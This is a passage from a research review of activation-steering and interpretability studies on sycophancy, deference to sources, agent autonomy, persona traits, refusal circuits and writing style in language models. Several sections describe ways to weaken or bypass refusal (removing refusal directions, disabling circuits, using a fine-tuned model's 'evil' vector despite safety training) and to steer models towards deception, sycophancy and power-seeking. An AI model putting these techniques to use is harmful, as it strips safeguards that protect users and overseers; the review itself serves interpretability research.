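Models also defer to claims that don't come from the user. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a wrong answer to trivia questions and varied who endorsed it. One version began "According to the verified source". In the other, the user claimed to be a domain expert and was "pretty sure" of the answer. Seven of eight models gave up between 45% and 88% of their previously correct answers when the wrong answer was attributed to the verified source.

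They computed one direction for each cue by subtracting activations on the plain question, then removed each direction in turn. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the model followed the wrong answer.

| Model | Direction removed | Wrong source | Wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | user | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
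| GPT-OSS-20B | user | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | user | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing each direction worked better on its own cue, although in OLMo-3.1 removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user slightly more than removing the user direction did. This separation did not appear in every model. In OLMo-2-32B, removing a direction for the ordinary assistant character reduced deference to sources as much as removing the source direction did. In Gemma-4-26B, no direction reliably controlled the behaviour.

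These different effects came from directions with cosines of 0.90 to 0.99. Such similar directions can still have different effects, because even at a cosine of 0.90, about 44% of a vector's length is perpendicular to the other vector. Kumar and Chopra suggest that a large shared part represents that someone has endorsed an answer, while a small remaining part varies with who endorsed it. To test the small part, they isolated the difference between the cues, with the shared part removed, and added it to the activations. Shifting the signal from source to user closed 55% to 61% of the gap in compliance without changing the prompt.

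The small part may encode credibility rather than identity, since a verified source sounds more reliable than a user who is pretty sure. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) give some support for this reading in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and found that the models followed a source's wrong answer more often when the prompt gave the source a better record of accuracy. When a user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answers mostly switched to the source's.

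Deference to users and to sources also rose and fell together. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, including on questions where the suggestion was correct. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. In open models, removing a small set of weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. This is consistent with both kinds of deference sharing a large mechanism, with a smaller part that distinguishes between speakers.

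Shapira and colleagues also told the models that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. The user's false belief swayed the models about as much as before. Politeness is normally for the listener's benefit, so this is evidence that factual sycophancy is more than politeness. It looks more like the models treat the user's belief as stronger evidence than it is.

### Deference in agents

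For an agent that uses tools to complete tasks, deference can also mean asking the user before acting. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, studied this in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. For each of five traits (autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, attitude to risk and deference), Yap trained a probe on SAE features and converted it into a steering vector. The vectors were nearly perpendicular (the largest cosine between any two was 0.086), but three of them changed the model's behaviour in much the same way across 50 tasks.

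| Vector added | Questions to the user per task | Other tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | 0.30 |
| Autonomy | 0.12 | 2.10 |
| Tool use | 0.34 | 1.48 |
| Deference | 0.38 | 1.22 |

Yap concludes that the traits share a single axis of agency, running from asking the user to acting alone. The vectors still produced different kinds of action. With the autonomy vector, for example, about half of the tool calls ran code, while the tool-use vector, applied more strongly, produced mostly web searches. Similarly, refusal directions shared an effect on whether the model refused but differed in the reason it gave.

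Oddly, adding deference made the model ask the user fewer questions. Yap's prompts defined deference as following instructions literally, avoiding challenges to the user and holding back suggestions. A model that does this may just carry out the task without asking. If so, the number of questions is a poor measure of deference in this sense.

The evidence for a single axis has other weaknesses. Yap scored a model as autonomous if it asked the user nothing and as deferential if it asked anything, so the two scores had to move in opposite directions. A model that stopped using tools altogether would also score as autonomous. This probably explains why the vectors for persistence and risk, which mostly suppressed tool use, had the largest effects on autonomy. Yap also didn't compare the vectors with random ones.

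The low cosines are also weak evidence that the traits are separate, because the vectors came from four different layers. Only the tool-use and risk vectors came from the same layer, and their cosine was −0.065. The safer conclusion is that three different vectors made this model ask fewer questions and take more actions.

### Is sycophancy a mixture of personality traits?

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, propose that sycophancy is a sum of simpler personality traits. They use HEXACO, a model of human personality with six broad traits, such as agreeableness and extraversion. For example, a model might be sycophantic because its activations combine high agreeableness with low conscientiousness:

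v(sycophancy) ≈ v(agreeableness) − v(conscientiousness)

If this were right, developers could reduce sycophancy by adjusting only the traits behind it. The first evidence came from cosine similarities in four Llama and Qwen models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Sycophancy was closest to extraversion and had little or no relation to conscientiousness, which doesn't fit the example above. The team wanted more varied wording in its data to reduce overlap between traits. Without that variety, the link to extraversion could reflect a lively, enthusiastic style.

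A follow-up paper, *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026), described three modes of sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B: agreeing out of warmth, flattering to win approval, and giving way to avoid conflict. They used system prompts to put the model in each mode across 948 situations. From layer 14 onwards, probes identified the mode perfectly, while a classifier given only the replies was right 57.8% of the time.

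The gap is less impressive than it seems, because the probes may have detected only which system prompt the model had received. When the team removed those prompts and used different kinds of social pressure instead, probes at layer 18 still reached 96.7%, but they could have been recognising the kind of situation. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the separation may reflect regularities in the text.

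The three modes also shared one dominant direction and differed only in smaller components. That would explain why a single vector can steer sycophancy in general, and it is consistent with sycophancy having several varieties. But it doesn't show that those varieties are combinations of personality traits, because the team built the traits into the descriptions of the modes. Neither study tested whether adding separate trait vectors together made a model sycophantic, so the idea that sycophancy is a mixture of traits remains a hypothesis.

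## Which layers and attention heads carry each trait

A trait can be readable in one part of a network but caused in another, because what one layer adds to the residual stream may stay readable in later layers that don't use it. Researchers therefore have to change a layer or head to find out whether it causes a trait. Changing a few attention heads often has a large effect on both styles and alignment-relevant traits. One study traced both kinds of trait to the same heads, although those heads may carry an instruction to play a role rather than the traits themselves.

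### Readable in many places, caused in few

Style may affect a large share of a model's neurons. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) found that 27,122 of 32,768 neurons (83%) in the later layers of GPT-2 Medium, a small early language model, responded differently to Herman Melville's story "Bartleby, the Scrivener" than to 14,000 words that GPT-4 wrote in imitation of it. This count includes neurons that responded to any difference between the texts, which probably differed in content as well as style, and all the genuine passages came from one story. It is therefore weak evidence about which neurons would make a model write like Melville. Gemma's shared slang features appeared at both layer 9 and layer 20, so informal register can also be detected at more than one depth.

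Alignment-relevant traits show the same spread. *COMPASS* (2026) finds that many heads encode whether a reasoning attempt is correct, but very few change the model's output when researchers intervene on them. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) accounts for this when selecting heads. It ranks them by how well a probe can distinguish replies that give in to the user from replies that keep to the evidence, then tests the top 24 and keeps only those whose removal reduces sycophancy.

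*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user challenges it. Steering the attention heads reduced these reversals most, while steering the MLPs sometimes did worse than the baseline. The paper attributes the difference to a gap between what a component represents and how it affects the model's behavior.

Probes can detect both kinds of trait in many places in the model, so finding them in the same layer is weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

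### Three heads for six traits

*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing where traits are located. It covers three safety-related traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) and three personality traits (humorous, passionate and "loser", a defeatist character) in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Hallucination here means inventing facts to seem knowledgeable, so it is the closest of the six to dishonesty.

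For each trait, the team used five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation. For example, one prompt told the model to be a humorous assistant and use jokes and puns, and its counterpart told it to be helpful and serious. The model answered 20 questions under each prompt. The team then took the difference between the model's mean activations over the two sets of replies to get a persona vector, a direction for a character trait. They computed separate vectors for the residual stream and for the output of every attention and MLP part.

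In the residual stream, the trait vectors changed direction gradually through the early layers, turned sharply after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama), and then stayed almost constant. Adding a vector to the attention output at that layer strongly induced the trait, while adding one to an MLP output had little effect at any layer. For hallucination in Qwen, however, steering worked best at layer 19.

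To find the heads responsible, the team gave each head i a contribution score:

sᵢ = pᵢ · p

Here pᵢ is the difference in means for what head i adds to the residual stream, and p is the same difference for the whole attention layer. Since p is the sum of all the pᵢ, the scores add up to |p|², and each head's score measures its share of the layer's persona vector. For example, if three heads contribute (3, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 1), their sum is (3, 2) and their scores are 9, 5 and −1. The first head supplies most of the vector, and the third head's contribution points slightly against it.

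Heads 3, 5 and 28 in layer 20 of Qwen were among the top contributors for all six traits, as were heads 24, 30 and 32 in layer 14 of Llama. Izawa and colleagues call these Style Modulation Heads. The same heads stood out when ranked by cosine similarity, so their high scores aren't just due to large outputs. Steering any one of them raised the trait scores, although the most effective head varied by trait.

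To test whether the traits depend on these heads, the team kept the trait prompts in place and set the outputs of high-scoring heads in Qwen to zero, first in layer 20, then in layers 20 and 15, then in layers 20, 15 and 19. Trait scores fell steeply, while removing random heads had no such effect. Replies stayed coherent, and scores on a test of general knowledge held steady. This is good evidence that the traits depend on a small set of heads, but weaker evidence that three heads alone govern them, because the set covered three layers.

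### Steering the heads instead of the whole layer

Izawa and colleagues also compared five places to steer: the residual stream after the MLP, the residual stream after attention, the whole attention output, the top heads alone, and the top heads plus the heads that work against the trait. They tried to strengthen each trait under a neutral prompt and suppress it under a trait prompt, which gave 12 conditions per model. GPT-4.1-mini scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Three human judges agreed with its choices in 92.8% of comparisons for traits and 91.7% for coherence.

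Each method's final score was the average trait strength it could achieve while keeping coherence at 80 or above. Steering only the top heads scored highest in 11 of the 12 conditions in Qwen and 9 of the 12 in Llama. For humour in Qwen, it scored 60.7, compared with 17.8 for steering the residual stream after the MLP, as researchers often do.

All three exceptions in Llama were attempts to strengthen a safety-related trait. In those cases, steering the residual stream after attention worked better than steering the heads, by a wide margin for hallucination (56.3 against 38.5). Steering the heads to strengthen safety-related traits also sometimes damaged general knowledge and instruction-following more than steering the residual stream did. The paper concludes that harmful responses are more than a matter of style and come from circuits that partly overlap with those for reasoning and following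 instructions.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. In Qwen, the heads were best for strengthening at least two of the three safety-related traits. Suppression also showed no split between the safety-related traits and the others, since the heads were best for suppressing all six traits in Llama. The evidence for a difference is strongest for hallucination, because it also peaked at another layer in Qwen. Inventing facts may well depend on more than the heads that set a character's manner, but this is only one trait in two models.

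No single layer stood out in two larger models, though some heads still contributed strongly to all six traits. In Gemma-3-12B, steering the attention output worked at several layers between 18 and 28. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it worked at layers 27, 32 and 39, and the best layer depended on the trait. The team suggests that larger models spread these functions more widely, but the two models also differ in design from the smaller ones, so size may not be the reason.

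### Traits or instructions to play a part?

The six traits share heads, but the team also elicited each one with a system prompt that told the model what kind of assistant to be. Only attention heads can carry the effect of that prompt to the tokens of the reply. A head that does this for any described character, funny or cruel, would contribute to all six persona vectors.

This explanation also fits the causal tests. Removing such a head would keep information in the character description from reaching the reply, which would weaken the trait. Adding the head's usual output under a neutral prompt would imitate the effect of a character description. All six vectors also contrast a character with a helpful assistant, so they may share a component for departing from the assistant's normal behaviour.

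Izawa and colleagues found that activations for 1,000 ordinary questions didn't show the same sharp changes at the same layers, so the turning point isn't a general feature of how the models process text. They also found that removing the heads in layer 20 of Qwen didn't lower its score on an instruction-following test. But that test asks for things like a particular format or length, and different heads could carry a description of a character.

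A better test would produce the same traits without describing a character. For example, a user could pressure the model to agree, or write casually enough that the model replies casually too. If the same heads still contributed most, they would probably carry the traits themselves. Even then, the traits could have different representations, since one head can write different vectors for different traits.

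The study also didn't test refusal or formality. Humour and passion are less clear examples of style than formality because they affect what a model says as well as how it says it. The result shows that prompted characters with very different values can depend on the same few heads, but not that honesty or refusal depends on them when the model hasn't been prompted to play a character.

### Refusal, flattery and verse compared

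*Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) used one method on three tasks: making a model refuse, making it less sycophantic, and making it answer in verse. Each task had 50 pairs of prompts, and the two prompts in each pair differed slightly. For verse, the instruction was "Respond in verse" in one prompt and "Respond in prose" in the other. For sycophancy, the user said they loved or hated a haiku and asked for a critique.

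The team used activation patching to rank heads by their causal effect. It copied a head's output from one prompt into the model's processing of a second prompt and measured how far this moved the model towards the response to the first. It compared this ranking with one based on probes and with random choices of heads. It then steered the selected heads with a difference in means, using ten strengths and twelve shares of the model's heads. The table gives the average success rate over all 120 settings.

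| Model | Task | Heads chosen by patching | Heads chosen by probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-14B | Refusal | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | Less sycophancy | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | Verse | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| OLMo-13B | Refusal | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| OLMo-13B | Less sycophancy | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| OLMo-13B | Verse | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | Refusal | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
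| SOLAR-10.7B | Less sycophancy | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | Verse | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Patching beat probes in eight of the nine rows, further evidence that the best places to read a trait aren't always the best places to change it. Patching's advantage over random heads, a rough measure of how concentrated a trait is, was 0.11 to 0.27 for refusal, 0.14 to 0.19 for sycophancy and 0.11 to 0.33 for verse. These ranges overlap, so refusal doesn't look consistently more or less concentrated than a literary style.

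Sankaranarayanan and colleagues describe verse as highly localised and sycophancy as easy to steer from almost anywhere. In Qwen, steering a random 3% of heads removed sycophancy from every reply at one setting. But steering a random 6% at the highest strength also produced verse 98% of the time, so no particular set of heads is essential for inducing verse. Steering all the heads at the lowest strength succeeded at least 94% of the time on every task in this model.

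The sycophancy result is also narrow, because it is based on how warmly a model reviews a haiku. That measures praise more than acceptance of false claims, and praise was already the part of deference that most resembled a style.

### Where refusal is decided and written

Sarvam-30B detects harm in its middle layers and produces the refusal later. Interventions by Kompella and Mahajan show that timing matters as well as location.

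Adding the harm direction at layer 10 during a single pass shifted that layer's activations toward refusing words, but the effect shrank within a few layers and had disappeared by the output. Adding the direction at every step of generation made the model refuse harmful requests it had been answering, and worked better at earlier layers. The model refused 93% of these requests when the direction was added at layer 8, 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. This suggests that whether the model refuses is largely settled by about layer 12 of its 19 layers.

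The change in activations that accompanies refusal grew in size from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at the last layer. Activations in the last layer are also unusually large, so these raw sizes overstate that layer's role in refusal.

Kompella and Mahajan estimated how much each component of Sarvam-30B raised or lowered the score of a refusing word. In this mixture-of-experts model, most layers send each token through a few of many small networks, called experts, instead of one large MLP. In the last layer, the experts raised the score by an estimated 9.5 and the attention heads lowered it by 8.9. Halving the output of those heads made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had been answering, with little loss of fluency. Doubling the output of the experts degraded the text.

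Editing or removing the individual heads that seemed most responsible for refusal had no effect on it. This test was weak because many of the replies were unfinished. Still, attributing a behaviour to a head gives only a hypothesis about what the head does. Estimates for Qwen3-30B-A3B showed the same arrangement, with late experts contributing to refusal and an attention layer counteracting it.

Formality may have a comparable early stage, in which a model detects that a situation calls for formal language, but researchers have rarely looked for one.

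### Circuits that carry a steering vector

Adding a refusal vector at a middle layer affects the reply only through the layers that follow. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced this effect in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B by looking for a circuit, a set of connections between components that is enough to reproduce it. About 8% to 11% of the connections recovered 85% of the effect when steering was active only in those connections and all others kept their unsteered values. Random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10%.

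Steering mainly changed the information that attention heads pass on, and had little effect on which tokens they draw it from. Steering lost only 8.8% of its effect on average when Cheng and colleagues fixed the attention weights at their unsteered values, but 64% when they fixed the information that the heads pass on. Blocking the steering vector's direct effect on the MLPs removed 45% of the effect, so attention heads are only part of the mechanism.

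Cheng and colleagues also compared refusal vectors made in three ways. The vectors' cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90%, and a circuit found with one vector could carry the effect of another. This helps explain why different vectors can produce the same behaviour, since later layers may route them through the same connections. Something similar could explain the nearly perpendicular vectors that Popp and colleagues found for an author's style, but Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal.

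These circuits begin at the layer where the team added the vector, so they can't show where an ordinary refusal comes from.

### Circuits that produce refusal and sycophancy

In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) studied refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B. For each trait, they looked separately for the connections that carry a steering vector's effect to the output and the earlier connections that produce the model's activation along that vector.

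Both refusal circuits were small. After the researchers removed the refusal direction throughout the model, restoring just 699 of 260,956 earlier connections (0.27%) recovered nearly all of the reading along that direction at layer 15. Separately, disabling a larger set of 3,000 connections cut refusals of harmful requests from 94% to 20%. Restoring only the reading along the refusal direction then recovered 94% of the lost tendency to refuse, as measured at the end of the prompt. In this model, the refusal direction is therefore close to a bottleneck for ordinary refusals of harmful requests.

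For sycophancy, by contrast, a small circuit of 2,998 connections carried almost all the effect of steering. Unrestricted steering lowered the sycophancy score assigned by a judge model from 80.2 to 38.7, and steering through only those connections lowered it to 39.4. But the researchers found no similarly small circuit that produced the sycophancy direction. When they measured the direction at the end of the prompt, it took 16,451 connections to meet their standard of 85% recovery. When they measured it over the reply, 14,656 connections weren't enough.

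Much of the ordinary sycophantic behaviour also depended on parts of the activation outside the reply direction. The researchers swapped activations between runs where the model was instructed to be sycophantic and runs where it was instructed not to be. Swapping only the component along the reply direction removed 30% of the model's shift towards sycophantic answers, swapping the rest removed 49%, and swapping the whole activation removed 81%.

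This result bears directly on the Style Modulation Heads, because both studies took sycophancy vectors from replies at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B. The findings are compatible if the three heads write much of the vector into the residual stream using the outputs of many earlier components.

The difference in circuit size makes the contrast between refusal and sycophancy look more certain than it is. Harmful requests triggered the refusals, while explicit instructions produced the sycophancy, and following an instruction may involve more of the network than detecting harm does. The researchers also disrupted the two directions in different ways, and they warn against comparing counts of connections across such tests. Without the same analysis for formality or verse, we can't tell whether a small or large circuit is unusual for a style.

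There is even less evidence about which individual heads are involved in lying. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu cite earlier work that found sycophancy and lying share a circuit, which would connect deference more closely to honesty than to tone. The heads in *COMPASS* affect whether the model's answers are correct, but a model can be wrong without lying. A test of which heads cause honesty would have to keep the model's knowledge fixed, change only whether it reports that knowledge truthfully, and then remove the heads that seem responsible.

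## How well each kind of trait can be steered

Researchers can steer both styles and alignment-relevant traits, but most studies use their own models, steering strengths and scoring methods, so their success rates aren't comparable. In a few studies that tested many traits with the same procedure, results varied widely within each kind. Exaggeration, sycophancy and inventing facts are among the easiest traits to strengthen, while rhyme is among the hardest. How far a trait moves depends heavily on how strongly the model already shows it, and probably also on how consistently examples with the trait differ from examples without it.

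### Fifty behaviours in one model

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours in five classes: personality traits, misalignment behaviours such as deception and sycophancy, persona archetypes such as pirates, public figures such as Marie Curie, and format cues such as capital letters. For each behaviour, they computed a difference in means at layer 15 from 200 examples. GPT-4.1 scored the steered replies from 0 to 100 for the behaviour and for coherence. For comparison, they prompted the unsteered model to adopt each behaviour.

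| Class | Steering | Prompting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 | +2.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 | +1.9 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 | −21.6 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 | −37.7 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can adjust a disposition the model already has but can't supply knowledge, such as the facts of Curie's life. On that view, misalignment behaviours would be dispositions, like extraversion and other personality traits. However, results for individual traits differed widely from the averages. Steering beat prompting by more than 60 points for hallucination but trailed it by 40 to 60 points for roles such as Marie Curie or a doctor.

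The ranking changes if we compare each class at its best steering strength. Persona archetypes and format cues then score highest, while personality traits and misalignment behaviours peak lower and decline sooner as the strength increases. Public figures do worst on both measures. The ranking changes partly because the gain over prompting depends on how well prompting works. Llama readily plays a pirate when prompted, which leaves steering little room to improve, but it manipulates or deceives less readily, which leaves more room.

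That can't explain the result for personality, because prompting worked about as well for personality traits as for archetypes. The averages and the peaks probably reflect different mixes of steering strengths. Alignment-relevant traits look easier to steer than archetypes on one measure and harder on the other, so the study doesn't show which are easier to steer overall.

Steered replies also had an average coherence of 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting, and their relevance to the question fell from about 80 to 44. The drop in relevance is a particular problem for the hallucination score, because an off-topic reply may contain unsupported claims for that reason alone.

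A fairer comparison would hold the damage to the model's abilities constant. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) does this by looking for the largest change in behaviour that keeps losses on a set of ability tests within a limit. Its vectors did much better than controls such as vectors built from shuffled labels, but they could still harm abilities the tests didn't cover, and their effects didn't always carry over to open-ended writing.

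### Format, register and rhyme

Among the format cues, Bas and Novak could steer double spacing well, but steering towards capital letters often worked less well than prompting. We can't infer much about register from either result. Double spacing is a rule about characters that a reply either follows or breaks, while formality comes in degrees and depends on vocabulary and syntax throughout the text.

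Format cues such as capital letters are also much more specific than traits like deception, so comparing the two changes both the kind of trait and the level of detail. The benchmark in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) separates these levels. One example goes from the broad aim of writing redundantly to restating each point, and then to using "i.e."

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested register and many other writing preferences by building 36 style vectors for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tuned the layer and strength for each vector, aiming to keep coherence at 75 or above. Formal and informal tone were among the ten most effective vectors in both models, as were bullet points, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. The ten least effective in both models included rhyme, tweet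 style, screenplay format and third-person perspective.

Steering capitalisation therefore worked well in one study and poorly in the other, although both used Llama 3.1 8B. Tuning may explain this, or capitalising a few words for emphasis may be easier than consistently following a rule about capital letters.

Subbiah and colleagues suggest that easily steered styles affect the whole text and resemble how models already write, while the hard ones matter more at particular points, such as the end of a line. This fits the evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme word before writing the line that ends with it. Verse may still be easy to induce if it doesn't have to rhyme. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues induced verse easily by steering all the attention heads in Qwen1.5-14B.

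A style vector that works on one task may not work on another. Subbiah and colleagues built their vectors from short general questions, and many had weaker effects on emails and especially on summaries, although the effect of the tweet-style vector became stronger. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) could steer the readability, sentiment, toxicity and topic of summaries, but strong steering produced repetition and false statements. Prompting alone preserved quality but gave weaker control, and combining prompting with steering gave the strongest control.

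### Defaults and departures from them

The broadest comparison comes from Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*. They tested persona vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and had GPT-OSS score each trait from 0 to 100. They classified each trait by its baseline score without steering and by its gain, which is the average change in score between no steering and the greatest strength, across the layers tested:

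- **Natural:** the baseline is at least 70 and the gain is at most 10.
- **Steerable:** the baseline is below 70, the gain is at least 10, and the score tends to rise with strength in at least one layer.
- **Intractable:** the baseline is below 70 and the gain is at most 10, or the model won't produce usable examples of the trait.

The table gives the number of steerable, natural and intractable traits, in that order.

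| Domain | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to patients (17 traits) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General style and disposition (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Teaching young children (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Working as an agent (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The general domain has only 18 traits for GPT-OSS because the model refused to write examples of "evil".

That domain includes both styles and alignment-relevant traits. In Qwen, hyperbole gained 42.3 points, impoliteness 40.8 and hallucination 38.6. In GPT-OSS, hyperbole gained 45.5 and sycophancy 32.7. The nine agent traits, which include acting ethically, gained an average of only 3.8 points in Qwen and 2.4 in GPT-OSS.

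Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mainly amplifies departures from a model's default behaviour and has little effect on the default itself. In the clinical domain, for example, models showed empathy and trustworthiness by default, while premature reassurance and excessive intimacy could be steered. On this account, how well a trait can be steered depends less on whether it is a value or a style than on whether the model already shows it. This would explain why steering changes both hallucination and hyperbole but barely changes ethical conduct or patience with a child.

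Part of this pattern follows from the scale. A trait that starts at 90 can't gain more than 10 points, so it counts as natural however well its vector works. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) describes the same ceiling for openness, which was near its maximum before steering. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), steering did little to make Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters more concise or diplomatic, because their answers already were. Emotional and creative behaviours started low and changed the most, but steering them severely reduced accuracy.

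How much steering can increase refusal depends on the test prompts. If a model already refuses every harmful request, steering can't add refusals there, but it can easily make the model refuse harmless requests.

Models under pressure also lie often enough for steering to make them more honest, as Herbster and colleagues' results for Llama-3.3-70B on MASK showed. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* reports that a single direction reduced dishonesty from four unrelated sources. On AuditBench, which measures how often investigators uncover a model's hidden behaviours, steering with this direction raised the discovery rate from about 0.4 to 0.85.

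Researchers would have to steer natural traits downwards as well to tell whether they resist steering or their scores are already near the maximum. Zeng and colleagues didn't do this systematically. They also didn't compare their vectors with random ones, so general disruption may account for some of the changes. In GPT-OSS, steering towards humour lowered the humour score by 27.4 points, which a ceiling can't explain. GPT-OSS also graded its own replies. The broad pattern is more certain than the exact labels. Moving the threshold for the gain to 5 or 15 relabelled up to ten traits per model, but almost all the agent traits remained natural.

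The team had no examples of the trait "evil" from GPT-OSS, so they couldn't compute a difference in means. A vector from a fine-tuned version of the model still shifted the original's behaviour. Safety training had therefore blocked the usual way of finding a direction without fully removing the model's response to one. This problem is more likely with harmful traits than with styles, because a model has little reason to refuse to write formally or exaggerate.

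### What predicts steerability

Bas and Novak found that traits were no easier to steer when examples with and without the trait were farther apart in activation space. Across their 50 behaviours, the correlation between this separation and the average trait score under steering was −0.045. Two other studies found that separation predicts steerability well, but they measured both quantities differently.

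Bas and Novak describe separation in one place as the size of the difference in activations, and in another as the difference in trait scores between the two sets of examples. Neither takes account of how much the examples vary within each set. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, include that variation by using a signal-to-noise ratio:

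SNR = |v|² / (total variance with the trait + total variance without it)

Here v is the difference in means between the two sets of examples for a trait. Suppose v has length 4 for each of two traits, so |v|² is 16. If the total variance in each set is 4 for the first trait, its ratio is 16/(4 + 4), or 2. If it is 40 for the second trait, the ratio is 16/(40 + 40), or 0.2. The second vector is just as long as the first, but it summarizes how individual examples differ much less well.

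Bhattarai and Alhanai tested six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 38 multiple-choice datasets. In every model, the ratio's correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82. They also tested the ratio's numerator, |v|², on its own, using the 26 datasets about personality and attitudes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Bas and Novak used, |v|² had a correlation of −0.03 with steerability, compared with 0.70 for the full ratio.

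This would resolve most of the dispute if Bas and Novak measured only the size of the vector, but two results don't fit this explanation. In the same Llama model, |v|² had a rank correlation of 0.49 with steerability, whereas Bas and Novak found −0.12. In the four Qwen and Gemma models, |v|² alone had ordinary correlations of 0.60 to 0.72 with steerability.

The two studies also measured success differently. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured how quickly the model's preference for one of two answers changed as they increased the steering strength. Bas and Novak scored written replies, many of which were incoherent. A trait could respond quickly on the first measure and still score poorly on the second if steering soon made the text incoherent.

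A longer vector also pushes the model further at the same α, which could by itself make vector size correlate with steerability. But the average cosine between the vector and the difference within each pair of examples doesn't depend on the vector's length, and it predicted steerability nearly as well (0.63 to 0.82).

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* supports this result with 36 multiple-choice datasets in Llama 2 7B. Steering had larger effects and backfired less often when the differences within pairs of examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two sets of examples overlapped less along the vector. Steering still moved about a third of all answers the wrong way, from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. Seven ways of prompting for the examples produced vectors whose cosine similarities with each other ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but largely the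 same datasets were easy to steer with each. Some behaviours therefore seem harder to steer in this model however the researcher builds the vector.

There is less evidence from open-ended writing. Zeng and colleagues predicted the gains for 32 traits moderately well from the vectors themselves, with rank correlations of about 0.6. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) also found a geometric predictor of how well individual SAE features can be steered: how crowded a feature's direction is by similar features. Separation relative to variation is therefore a credible predictor, but the evidence for it is strongest for multiple-choice answers.

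One possible reason is that noisy examples give a poor estimate of the direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai created artificial activations with a known direction and found that the computed vector matched it more closely when the signal-to-noise ratio was higher (rank correlation 0.91). In the real models, the ratio predicted steerability within the personality, truth and safety datasets. They didn't test writing styles, but if honesty turned out to be harder to steer than formality, the cause could be noisier examples rather than a different kind of representation.

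Steering can also fail because it follows a straight line when the trait does not. *Curveball Steering* (2026) compares ordinary steering with a method that follows a curved path. The curved method worked better for three of four behaviours in both models tested, especially for power-seeking in Llama-3.2-1B. Its results for four tones were mixed, and it did the same as or worse than ordinary steering for excitement and sadness. These results suggest that behaviours may be less linear than tones, but the paper used a judge model to score open-ended replies for the tones and a different measure for the behaviours.

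### Prompts that override steering

A character description in the prompt can cancel the effect of steering along a personality direction. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a personality questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, and used the results to find a direction for each of five broad traits. They then asked the model to choose the five statements that suited it best from five extraverted and five introverted ones. Steering along the extraversion direction switched its choices from one group to the other. When they added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt, steering had no effect at any strength. Steering also made little visible difference to open-ended answers.

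The method may be partly responsible, because Frising and Balcells added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, while most studies add it throughout the reply. Steering can override a prompt in other set-ups. Izawa and colleagues, for example, used it to suppress both humour and sycophancy in a model instructed to show them. So whether steering can override a prompt doesn't distinguish styles from values either.

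### Combining vectors

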